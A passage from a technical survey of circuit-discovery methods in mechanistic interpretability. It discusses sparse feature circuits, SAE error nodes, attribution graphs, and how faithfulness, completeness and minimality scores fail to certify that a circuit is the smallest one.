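Marks and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of subject–verb agreement. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do". They varied T_N and measured faithfulness as the share of the model's performance that a circuit recovers under mean ablation. For comparison, they built circuits from neurons, which they define as the individual coordinates of the same activation vectors.

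| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature circuit that recovers most of the performance | about 100 nodes | about 500 nodes |
| Neuron circuit that recovers half of the performance | about 1,500 neurons | about 50,000 neurons |
| Ablations that eliminate performance, features | a few | a few |
| Ablations that eliminate performance, neurons | hundreds | thousands |
| Circuit chosen for close study | 86 nodes, faithfulness 0.21 | 223 nodes, faithfulness 0.21 |

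Marks and colleagues scored the circuits on held-out prompts. They left out the first third of each circuit because early components respond to particular words, and those words differ between the prompts used to find the circuits and the prompts used to score them.

In their ablation tests, Marks and colleagues measure completeness as the performance that remains when they ablate the circuit and keep everything else. Ablating a few features was enough to eliminate this performance, even with all the error nodes in place. So the model depends heavily on those few features, but the test provides little evidence about the other nodes in a circuit of 100, because ablating more nodes can't show whether they matter once performance is gone.

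Marks and colleagues tuned the threshold to get circuits small enough to annotate by hand, with a faithfulness just above 0.2. In these circuits, some features detect the subject's number and promote matching verb forms, while others carry that number to the end of the relative clause. This is a plausible account of how the models match the verb to the subject, but the circuits recover only about a fifth of the models' performance.

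An average score can also hide large differences between prompts. The blog post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B with attribution patching in place of integrated gradients. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.833. On some prompts the model barely preferred the right verb, which made those prompts' scores extreme. On the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts where the model was confident, the average fell to 0.526. The circuit worked well on about half of these and failed almost completely on the rest. The post calls its results preliminary, and they don't directly correct the published figures because it used a different score to select nodes.

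The smallest circuit is the wrong goal for some purposes. Removing a classifier's reliance on gender, for example, calls for finding every feature that carries gender, including redundant ones that a smallest circuit would leave out. In the 2024 preprint of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a classifier was trained to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it relied on gender. The filter returned 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. Ablating those 55 raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 61.9% to 88.5%.

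### What the error nodes carry

Feature circuits look much smaller than neuron circuits partly because of the error nodes. Each counts as one node, but in Pythia-70M it holds a vector of 512 numbers. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison with neurons unfair. (The comparison is also open to dispute on other grounds: *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* takes the side of neurons in its title.)

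A worse dictionary can lead to a smaller faithful circuit, because more of the computation moves into the error nodes. In the extreme case, every f_i is always zero, and the error nodes contain the whole activation apart from a constant. On a six-token prompt, a circuit of 19 × 6 = 114 error nodes would then reproduce Pythia-70M perfectly without explaining any of its computation.

According to the preprint, the errors in the real dictionaries account for 1–15% of the variance of Pythia-70M's activations. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream error nodes from their circuits, faithfulness dropped sharply and stayed low even in large circuits. Removing only the attention and MLP error nodes reduced faithfulness less.

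*What is the functional role of SAE errors* ablated the residual stream's error nodes at the last token, in all layers but the last two, on the prompts where Gemma-2-2B was confident. Faithfulness fell to 0.13, even though the rest of the model was left intact. Resetting about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 to their original values brought it back to roughly 0.8. The post's summary describes the damage as completely reversible, but that is true only of a variant that used zero ablation and restored more features.

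One explanation is that the errors contain intermediate steps in computing those features. Another is that they contain features the dictionary failed to learn, and the experiments don't settle which is right. Either way, leaving out the error nodes would remove something the model needs, but including them adds parts that nobody can yet interpret.

The errors also interact. Ablating the errors in short ranges of early layers usually left faithfulness at 0.8 or above, but ablating all the errors in layers 11 to 18 reduced it to about 0.3.

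### The smallest circuit in which dictionary?

The network's architecture fixes its heads and neurons, but features come from a dictionary learned in a separate training run. Two equally good dictionaries can divide the same activation differently.

Suppose a network represents a plural subject by the activation 0.8v, where v has length 1, and its output is the component along v, which is 0.8. One dictionary has a single feature with direction v. A second has four features with the same direction, one each for people, animals, places and objects, and a third has ten narrower features, also with direction v. Suppose each prompt activates exactly one feature in each dictionary, and the narrower features within a dictionary are active equally often. All three dictionaries reconstruct the activation without error and with the same total feature activation, so they score the same on the training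 objective.

Zero-ablating the single feature lowers the output by 0.8 on every prompt. Zero-ablating one of the four features lowers it by 0.8 on a quarter of the prompts, or by an average of 0.2 across all prompts.

| Features for "plural subject" | Average effect of each | Nodes kept at T_N = 0.1 | Smallest circuit faithful on all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 4 | 4 |
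| 10 | −0.08 | 0 | 10 |

The network computes the same thing in all three cases, but the smallest faithful circuit grows from one node to ten. The filter's circuit grows to four nodes and then drops to zero, because each of the ten effects is below the threshold.

Circuit size also depends on where researchers place the dictionaries. If every layer's residual stream has its own dictionary, a piece of information that passes unchanged through ten layers needs a node in each layer, because mean-ablating any one of those nodes would erase it.

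The smallest circuit is therefore defined only relative to a given dictionary. Searching over dictionaries as well would not make the answer more objective, because the search could select a dictionary that leaves the computation in its errors. Circuit size also depends on how coarse the units are. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) prunes down to single neurons and reports that many neurons are irrelevant even inside components that coarser methods identify as important. A circuit of a few large components may thus include many neurons that the behaviour doesn't need.

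### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use another kind of dictionary, the cross-layer transcoder. Its features predict the outputs of the MLPs instead of reconstructing activations, and each feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. It can therefore merge steps that a separate dictionary for each layer would list one by one. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from separate dictionaries contained a path of length seven with only Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer transcoder reduced that path to features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues warn that this merging may hide steps the model really performs.

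An attribution graph describes the computation on a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the errors and the possible outputs. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed, so that the total input to each feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. Effects on the output still aren't always additive, because a feature switches off when its input falls below a threshold.

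The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge weight, and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix A.
2. Compute B = A + A² + A³ + …, which adds up all paths between each pair of nodes. The strength of a path is the product of its edges.
3. Score each node by its total influence on the outputs, weighted by their probabilities.
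4. Keep the highest-scoring nodes until they account for about 80% of the total influence.
5. Score the remaining edges in a similar way, and keep those that account for about 98%.

Apart from rounding at the cutoff, step 4 finds the smallest set of nodes with the required share of the total score. Like EAP, it solves an easy problem exactly, so the quality of the result depends on the quality of the score. Suppose three features contribute +5, −5 and +1 to an output, for a total of 1. Their shares of the influence are 45%, 45% and 9%, because the shares are computed from absolute values and the +5 and −5 don't cancel. At a limit of 80%, the rule keeps only one of the two large features, since keeping both would exceed the limit. That feature alone gives +5 or −5, while the discarded +1 feature alone would have given the correct total.

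The limit largely determines the size of the graph, as four versions for one prompt about an acronym show. The completeness score here is an estimate, taken from the graph's weights, of how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for. Pruned nodes count as errors. (This differs from the completeness that Marks and colleagues measure by ablation.)

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
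|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Ameisen and colleagues say they chose their thresholds by hand, to preserve important paths while keeping graphs readable. They call the thresholds arbitrary, which does not amount to claiming that the graphs are minimal. They also consider it too restrictive to look only for strictly necessary parts, because several mechanisms often work in parallel and each may be worth knowing about. For their published diagrams, they group similar features by hand and leave out parts they consider necessary but "boring". They deliberately don't measure whether these simplified versions are sufficient.

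They test the influence scores by ablating features in the original model. Over 20 prompts, the score for one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This supports using the scores as a guide to individual effects, but it doesn't test whether the kept nodes are jointly sufficient or whether a smaller set would be too.

Because these methods score nodes separately, they need little compute to apply at scale once a dictionary exists. Marks and colleagues automatically grouped text into thousands of narrow behaviours and computed a circuit for each, though they describe evaluating these circuits as an open problem. Training the dictionary takes much more compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with five million features for the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 3,844 hours on an H100 GPU.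 According to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, researchers from several organizations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the attribution-graph work.

In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) state the size-limited problem explicitly. They look for the subgraph of size s that best approximates the full model's output, which means minimizing loss within a size budget. Their method, s-Trace, estimates this subgraph. In a variety of language models, a small subgraph, mostly of nodes in early layers, could reconstruct the most probable part of the output distribution. Because s-Trace only estimates the best subgraph, this result gives only an upper limit on the size needed for that part of the output.

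## What do faithfulness and completeness scores measure in place of optimality?

None of these heuristics comes with a proof about the circuit it returns, so researchers score the circuit afterwards. The usual criteria are faithfulness, completeness and minimality. They go back to *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues used them to judge a hand-found circuit of 26 attention heads for indirect object identification (IOI), a name-completion task.

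### How much of the performance a circuit recovers

Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness as |F(M) − F(C)|, where F is the average logit difference, M is the full model and C is the circuit. The full model's logit difference was 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's performance.

A gap of 0.46 would mean something else on a task where the model's logit difference was 20. Marks and colleagues therefore normalize the score:

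faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Here m is the average of any performance metric and ∅ is the empty circuit, with everything ablated. Suppose the model scores 4, the circuit scores 3.4 and the empty circuit scores 1. The faithfulness is then (3.4 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.8. Dividing 3.4 by 4 would give 0.85, but it would also give the empty circuit 0.25.

A circuit scores 0 if it does no better than the fully ablated model and 1 if it matches the full model. It can also score above 1, for example if it leaves out heads that lower the score of the right name, so a higher score doesn't always mean a closer match. Because m is an average, a circuit that scores 2 on half of the prompts and 0 on the other half gets a 1, the same as a circuit that matches the full model on every prompt. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) avoids this by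 measuring the size of the difference between the circuit and the full model on each prompt before averaging.

### Two definitions of completeness

A faithful circuit can omit much of what the model uses. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical chains of components, C1 and C2, whose results pass through an OR gate. C1 alone is faithful, but an explanation of the model should include both.

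Marks and colleagues test for omissions by computing the faithfulness of the circuit's complement, M∖C:

(m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

The ideal value is 0. In the example, the complement of C1 still contains C2 and performs the task perfectly, so the score is 1.

The definition in Wang and colleagues' paper is much more demanding. For *every* subset K of C, the incompleteness score

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

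should be small. In other words, if we remove the same heads from the circuit and from the model, the two should still behave alike. With K = ∅, the score is the faithfulness gap. With K = C, it compares the empty circuit with the complement, which is what Marks and colleagues do. Faithfulness and complement-based completeness are therefore two of the conditions in this definition, and the others concern partial removals.

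A circuit can get perfect results on both of the simpler scores and still behave differently from the model when part of the circuit is removed. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least two of its three units A, B and D are active. The circuit {A, B} outputs 1, like the model, and its complement {D} outputs 0, so both scores are perfect. But if we remove A, the circuit has only B and outputs 0, while the model still has B and D and outputs 1.

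### Minimality after some removal

Wang and colleagues call a circuit minimal if every element v matters after *some* removal. For each v in C, there must be a set K of other elements of C for which

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. This is not one of the four grades of minimality that Hadad and colleagues distinguish. The circuit C1 ∪ C2 meets the condition, because once C2 is gone, every part of C1 is essential, and vice versa. Yet it is twice the size of the smallest faithful circuit. It isn't even quasi-minimal, since no single removal breaks faithfulness. Wang and colleagues intend this. They want everything the model uses for the task and nothing irrelevant, which is a different goal from the fewest elements that suffice.

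The definitions of completeness and minimality both involve a huge number of subsets. A circuit of 26 heads has 2^26 = 67,108,864 subsets, and checking completeness means running both the circuit and the model for each one. At one run per second, this would take more than four years. For minimality, each head has 2^25 possible sets K, about 34 million. The 68-edge circuit that ACDC found for Greater-Than has about 3 × 10^20 subsets.

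Wang and colleagues call the full search for completeness intractable, so they use three methods to look for sets K with high incompleteness scores. They try ten random sets, whole classes of heads (such as all the name movers), and sets built greedily, one head at a time. The first two methods find only small scores, but the greedy search finds sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The four greedy sets they list contain four to seven heads from several classes and have no obvious interpretation.

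The greedy search may have missed worse sets, so 3.09 is only a lower bound on the worst case. Sampling can refute completeness in this sense but can't confirm it. Minimality is easier to establish, because one suitable K is enough for each head. Wang and colleagues found one for each of the 26 heads, but some effects were small, and the definition doesn't specify how large a change has to be. For two backup name movers, the change was 0.04, about 1% of the model's logit difference, and it appeared only when the name movers and the negative heads were removed.

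Sampled scores also vary a great deal. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, ran ACDC with five random seeds and estimated incompleteness from random sets K. With five sets, the average was 1.1 and the standard deviation was 1.6, which fell to 0.6 with 30 sets. A complement-based measure had a standard deviation of 0.13, which is why they recommend it. But it is stable because it tests only the removal of the whole circuit. On the model with three units, it would give the same misleading score every time.

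### Admissible circuits and the best circuit

A faithfulness score shows whether a circuit is admissible, meaning that it satisfies the constraint L(C) ≤ ε or a similar limit on the score's distance from 1. It doesn't compare the circuit with other admissible circuits, which always include the full network.

If a circuit of 68 edges passes the test, the smallest faithful circuit has at most 68 edges. To show that our circuit is within ten edges of the optimum, we would have to show that no circuit of 57 or fewer edges is faithful. This is a lower bound, like the one in the street-lamp problem, and we can't calculate an optimality gap in size without one. Faithfulness, completeness and minimality scores are computed from only one circuit, its parts and its complement. Based on these scores alone, the gap could be anything from 0 to 67 edges.

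Wang and colleagues' own comparison shows that a circuit's scores reveal little about smaller alternatives, which one can learn about only by finding them. They tested a "naïve" circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative heads and had fewer of some other types. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the published circuit. If a gap of 0.46 is acceptable, then the smallest faithful circuit has at most half as many heads as the published one. This doesn't count against the published circuit, which was also meant to be complete. The naïve circuit did clearly worse on completeness tests that used random sets and whole classes of heads, though both circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores under the greedy search.

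For example, in the network with 50 cancelling pairs and zero ablation, the single unit that outputs x has a faithfulness of 1, and its complement sums to zero and scores 0. The full network of 101 units also has a faithfulness of 1, and its empty complement scores 0. Both circuits are perfect by both measures, as is every other circuit with exactly one more positive unit than negative units. In total, there are about 2 × 10^29 perfect circuits.

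The stricter criteria don't separate the largest circuit from the smallest either. Because the units' outputs add up, removing any of the circuit's units from both the circuit and the model leaves their outputs equal, so every incompleteness score is 0. Removing any unit changes the output by x, so all 101 units count as necessary.

Scores do bound how far a circuit is from optimal in the other form of the problem, which asks for the lowest loss within a size budget. KL divergence is never negative, so a circuit with a loss of 0.05 is at most 0.05 worse than the best circuit of its size. The same reasoning applies to the distance between a normalized score and 1. This bound is informative for a circuit that scores 0.98, but much less for the 86-node feature circuit with a score of 0.21, which could be up to 0.79 further from 1 than the best 86-node circuit.

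### Faithfulness at many sizes

Most methods can return circuits of any size, depending on a threshold or budget. Researchers therefore often plot faithfulness against size, and a curve that approaches 1 early means the method finds small faithful circuits. The curve for the best possible circuits would approach 1 at least as early, but nobody knows exactly how early.

CPR and CMD, the two area scores of *MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), summarize such curves. If f(C_k) is the normalized faithfulness of the circuit a method returns when it may keep a share k of the edges, then

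CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk,

with both integrals running from k = 0 to k = 1. CPR stands for integrated circuit performance ratio, and CMD for integrated circuit–model distance. The benchmark has two scores because papers had used "faithfulness" for two different aims. Some wanted components that improve performance, while others wanted every component with a strong effect, good or bad. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the summary of a competition based on MIB, CPR may suit the first aim and CMD may be better for explaining the full algorithm.

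CPR has no upper limit. A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would score 1, but Nikankin and colleagues report values above 5 for name completion in Gemma-2, so the circuits' average performance was more than five times the model's. CPR and CMD also evaluate different circuits, because MIB's implementation ranks edges by their signed scores for CPR and by their absolute scores for CMD.

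The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and joins the points with straight lines. The sizes are very unevenly spaced, and we can calculate how much each contributes to the area.

| Share of edges kept | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% | 1.4% |
| 2%, 5% and 10% | 13.5% |
| 20%, 50% and 100% | 85% |

By this calculation, circuits that recovered nothing at any size below 100% would have a CMD of about 0.75, which matches the published score of 0.75 for random circuits in GPT-2 Small on name completion.

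The small circuits that matter most for minimality therefore hardly affect either score. Suppose a method's circuits recovered none of the model's performance with up to 1% of the edges (about 325 in GPT-2 Small) and matched the model exactly from 2% upwards. Its CMD would be 0.014, which is better than the best value in MIB's table for that model and task (0.02).

*MIB* presents the areas as a way to capture faithfulness and minimality together. It also acknowledges that the best and worst possible values are hard to anticipate, and calls its version of minimality useful "primarily as a relative comparison point". On name completion in GPT-2 Small, edge attribution patching has a CMD of 0.03, which is clearly better than the 0.38 for the version that scores whole nodes. Part of the difference arises because the benchmark counts including a node as including all its outgoing edges. A CMD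 of 0.03 can't be more than 0.03 above the optimum, but with these weights, we can infer almost nothing from that about how small a faithful circuit could be.

Researchers mostly use the scores to rank methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compares the CMD scores of a new attribution method, RelP, with the published scores of older methods on Llama 3.1. *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods* (2025) combines several existing methods and reports the best scores of any method on the benchmark's leaderboard, with the lowest CMD and the highest CPR.

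The ranking is open to dispute. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalizes methods for correctly identifying harmful components. These components have large absolute scores, so they enter the circuit early, lower its performance and raise the CMD. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to find important components, but the penalty is appropriate if the aim is a circuit that behaves like the model, because the circuit contains the harmful components without enough of the helpful ones that offset them.

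### Testing a circuit against chance

Shi and colleagues replace scores with statistical tests. They apply three strict tests to six circuits from earlier work. Two are the known circuits of networks compiled with tracr. The other four were found by hand and are for name completion, Greater-Than, Docstring and induction.

| Test | A circuit passes if the test finds no evidence that | Circuits that pass |
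|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | circuit or model outscores the other on clearly more than half of the prompts | both tracr circuits |
| Independence | the model without the circuit still has scores related to the full model's | both tracr circuits, induction |
| Minimality | some edge matters as little as an edge added at random | both tracr circuits, induction, Docstring |

For the minimality test, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record how much the output changes. They repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit. An edge of the original circuit counts as unnecessary unless removing it has a clearly larger effect than 90% of these removals. They test one edge at a time, so passing is evidence for something like local minimality. The circuit could still contain a group of edges that can be removed together, and a smaller faithful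 circuit could exist elsewhere in the network.

The equivalence test uses only whether the circuit or the model scores higher on each prompt. A circuit that always scores 0.001 below the model therefore fails, although almost any tolerance would accept it. A circuit that scores far above the model on half of the prompts and far below it on the rest passes. Passing any of the three tests means only that the data didn't reveal a problem. With few prompts, a test may miss large differences, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests do so.

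Two less strict tests compare the circuit with random ones, which Shi and colleagues build from random paths between input and output. The *sufficiency* test checks whether the circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of a chosen size. The name-completion and Greater-Than circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the other two hand-found circuits passed against random circuits with 30%, so the four circuits are clearly not arbitrary collections of edges.

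But a circuit that beats random circuits may still be far from the best. Each comparison uses 100 random circuits. If a circuit beats all of them, we can be 95% confident only that it would beat at least 97% of circuits generated the same way. Even if a 68-edge circuit in GPT-2 Small were more faithful than all but a billionth of the other 68-edge circuits, there could still be 10^201 that are at least as faithful.

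The *partial necessity* test compares the damage from ablating the circuit with the damage from ablating random edges. All four hand-found circuits passed when the random edges came from outside the circuit, but Docstring failed when they came from the whole model. For name completion and Greater-Than, ablating the entire model with corrupted inputs did less damage than ablating only the circuit. Shi and colleagues conclude that this kind of test is not enough to judge a circuit, particularly with corrupted inputs.

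They also removed edges from the hand-found circuits, starting with those that mattered least. They could remove about half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit and a fifth of those in the name-completion circuit without losing faithfulness. This gives a better upper bound on the size of the smallest circuit than the original papers did, but still no lower bound.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

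Chen and colleagues explain why faithfulness and completeness favour different circuits. They classify the edges that enter a component by how the component combines them. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and each input to an ADDER gate contributes separately.

Which edges a method finds depends on the direction of the ablation. *Noising* starts from the clean run and replaces activations with corrupted ones, as ACDC and EAP do. *Denoising* starts from the corrupted run and restores clean activations. For two inputs that are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, the outputs are as follows:

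| Gate | Clean run | One input corrupted (noising) | Corrupted run | One input restored (denoising) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Noising changes the output of AND and ADDER gates, so it reveals all their edges. Denoising does the same for OR and ADDER gates. Under noising, ACDC and Edge Pruning each keep one edge of an OR gate, while EAP finds none. The same happens to AND gates under denoising.

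Chen and colleagues derive the smallest set of edges that maximizes each score. For the best faithfulness, a circuit needs every AND and ADDER edge and one edge from each OR gate. For the best complement-based completeness, it needs every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate, since removing one input disables the gate. A high completeness score is therefore no evidence that a faithful circuit is small, because achieving that score may require edges that the smallest faithful circuit leaves out.

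To recover all three types, they run each method in both directions and add the two losses or, for EAP, the two scores. This at most doubles the computation. Testing combinations of edges could also find OR gates, but they reject this as "an NP problem". Their only argument is that N nodes have 2^N combinations, which doesn't prove that the problem is hard.

The experiments tested the approach on GPT-2 Small with three tasks. The table shows accuracy on name completion after the circuit is removed, so lower values mean greater completeness.

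| Method | Edges | Noising | Denoising | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 100 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| ACDC | 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| EAP | 100 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| EAP | 1,000 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Edge Pruning | 100 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Edge Pruning | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

EAP improves most, as the theory predicts. Denoising alone accounts for most of the gain in nearly every row, but it produces less faithful circuits. Combining noising and denoising produces circuits about as faithful as those from noising alone for ACDC and Edge Pruning, and more faithful ones for EAP. Removing any of the 100-edge circuits still leaves the model with at least half its accuracy, so none of them is close to complete.

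Runs with different random seeds also agreed more. For 1,000-edge circuits on name completion, the average number of edges by which two runs differed fell by about 90 for Edge Pruning and about 22 for ACDC. This fits the idea that noising picks arbitrarily among the inputs of an OR gate.

The analysis doesn't cover every way that components can interact. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two directions can't identify XOR gates. Their definition of an ADDER gate also assumes that removing any input weakens the result, which isn't true when inputs have opposite signs. In the network with cancelling pairs, noising or denoising any of the 101 units has an effect. The procedure would therefore label all of them as ADDER edges and keep every one, although a single unit is enough.

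## Does a better score mean a better circuit?

The heuristics are all meant to find circuits with high faithfulness scores, and researchers choose among the results using the same scores. Better search helps only if higher-scoring circuits are also better circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this by comparing circuits of equal size.

### Misranked circuits

Each circuit in their experiments has two scores, F and Q. F is its faithfulness on 100 validation prompts, measured by negative KL divergence, so higher is better. Q is the share of its answers on 100 other prompts that match the full model's answers, including the model's mistakes. On Greater-Than, any valid year counts. They measure Q only under resampling, where edges outside the circuit carry activations from another prompt, but they measure F under resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation.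 A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the lower Q has the higher F.

The first experiment involves no search method, so any misranking must come from the scores. Geng and colleagues start from a known circuit and replace between one component and 75% of its components with components from outside it. They use the circuits found by hand for four tasks in pretrained models and the circuits of ten small models from InterpBench, a benchmark of models with known mechanisms. The table shows how often pairs of edited circuits were misranked on the four pretrained-model tasks, with the average loss in Q, in percentage points, in brackets.

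| Task | F under resampling | F under mean ablation | F under zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 6.1% (2.75) | 24.7% (6.27) | 19.5% (14.99) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.21) | 6.2% (1.09) | 53.4% (25.52) |
| Docstring | 5.6% (1.46) | 12.7% (3.63) | 18.6% (5.46) |
| Acronym completion | 7.8% (4.01) | 20.2% (15.70) | 33.8% (25.48) |

If Q is the right standard, zero ablation is no better for choosing between these Greater-Than circuits than a coin toss, which would misrank about half of the pairs. On one InterpBench task, zero ablation misranked 70.1% of pairs, with an average loss of 55 points. But it did better than mean ablation when Geng and colleagues compared edited name-completion circuits with the original, misranking 3.9% of the pairs while mean ablation misranked 33.9%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* showed in 2024 that a circuit's score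 depends on the ablation. These results show that the ablation can also change which of two circuits scores higher.

The second experiment compares circuits that search methods returned. Geng and colleagues ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP 30 times each on every task. Edge-SP is a gradient-based method that learns which edges to keep. They made each circuit the same size as the known one and compared only circuits from the same method and task. These are the results for the four pretrained-model tasks.

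| Method | F under resampling | F under mean ablation | F under zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

Changing the metric makes little difference. Under resampling, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of all these pairs, logit difference 16.4% and probability difference 17.6%. Across the three ablations, all three metrics agreed on the wrong ranking in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, although the higher-scoring circuit was worse by five points or more in only 144 of these.

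### How much better is the better circuit?

The losses under resampling are small. On a task with one answer per prompt, Q is computed from 300 answers, because each of the 100 prompts is run with activations from three other prompts. A loss of one point is therefore three answers, which another sample of prompts could easily reverse. Circuits from the same method are often similar in quality, so they would be hard to rank by any measure. The edited circuits differ more, but resampling still misranked only 333 of about 50,500 pairs (0.7%) by five points or more. Under zero ablation the figure was 21%, which is much too high to be noise.

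However, Geng and colleagues measured Q under resampling. The columns for mean and zero ablation therefore compare those ablations with resampling, and Q does not reflect the success of a circuit that works well only under zero ablation. If they had measured Q under zero ablation, resampling might have looked like the unreliable choice.

F and Q can also rank circuits differently for a good reason. Suppose the model gives two answers probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. A circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 has a divergence of only 0.0008, but its top answer is different from the model's. Another circuit gives them 0.99 and 0.01, so it has the same top answer as the model but a divergence of 1.57. Q ranks the second circuit higher, although the first is arguably the better copy.

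Geng and colleagues defend Q by showing that it falls as they replace more of a known circuit. On name completion, it drops from 99.0% for the original circuit to an average of 47.7% when they replace three quarters of the edges. The known circuits in InterpBench all score above 97%. But the hand-found Docstring circuit scores only 34%, and circuits from three of the four methods score higher on average. Geng and colleagues accept that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing the model's mechanism, so their results concern only behaviour.

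### Restoring some of the model's signals

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to *context distortion*. A circuit's components normally receive input from the whole network. When an ablation replaces part of that input, the components operate under unusual conditions, and a circuit may score well because it happens to tolerate the replacements.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs from the second experiment that differed in Q by at least half a point and were misranked on both sets of prompts. They then restored some of the edges outside the circuits to their original values from the full model and checked whether F now ranked the pair correctly. They tried up to 50 random selections of edges per pair, and counted a selection only if it corrected the ranking on the validation prompts and then on the held-out ones.

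This reversed 96 of the 100 misrankings, including 49 of the 50 that occurred under resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of edges was enough, typically 17 edges into a single component.

The result shows that the ranking can depend on a few replaced inputs. It is weaker evidence that the replacements caused the error, because the experiment covers only misranked pairs. With 50 attempts, the same procedure might also overturn many correct rankings, especially close ones. Geng and colleagues point out that the restored values may also supply information that the circuit could not compute by itself, so they don't propose this as a new faithfulness score.

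If the score sometimes favours the worse circuit, even a perfect search for the highest score could pick the worse circuit. It might do so more often than a weaker search, because the more circuits a search compares, the more likely it is that the top one scores well because of the ablation. Something similar happened with attribution scores, when an integer program found the highest total score but often failed to improve faithfulness.

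### Seven analytic choices

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the ablation and six other choices a researcher has to make: the discovery objective, the corrupted prompts, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt format and the random seed. The experiment used edge attribution methods on name completion in GPT-2 Small, and all the options came from published implementations. One discovery objective crashed on every run, which left 15,840 combinations. Some circuit met the threshold in 7,561 of them.

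A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Each statement gives the part of the network that dominates the circuit (early, middle or late layers) and the circuit's size class. Two combinations chosen at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) was that a large circuit in the early layers produced the behaviour, and the next most common (28.5%) was that a small circuit in the late layers did.

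Using the same metric lowers the rate of disagreement from 73.2% to 59.4%, while matching any one of the other choices lowers it by about three points at most. Circuit size matters more, and the rate is 27.1% when the statement gives only the layers and we compare only circuits of equal size. Random circuits disagree 38.2% of the time under the same conditions, so the methods agree more often than chance, but the locations they identify still depend on the settings.

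Mahale also reports that the median pair of circuits has only 4% of its edges in common. This partly reflects differences in circuit size. The circuits range from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a 10-edge circuit inside a 10,000-edge one has an overlap of 0.1%. From the number of circuits at each size, we can calculate that 47% of pairs differ in size by a factor of 25 or more. These pairs could not overlap by more than 4% even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one.

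The study covers one model and one task. But each combination of settings defines its own optimization problem, so better search would not necessarily make the statements agree.

### Several circuits with a perfect score

Even with all the settings fixed, more than one circuit can pass the test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to test every circuit. One network, which computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, contains 85 circuits that give the right answer on every validation input when run alone.

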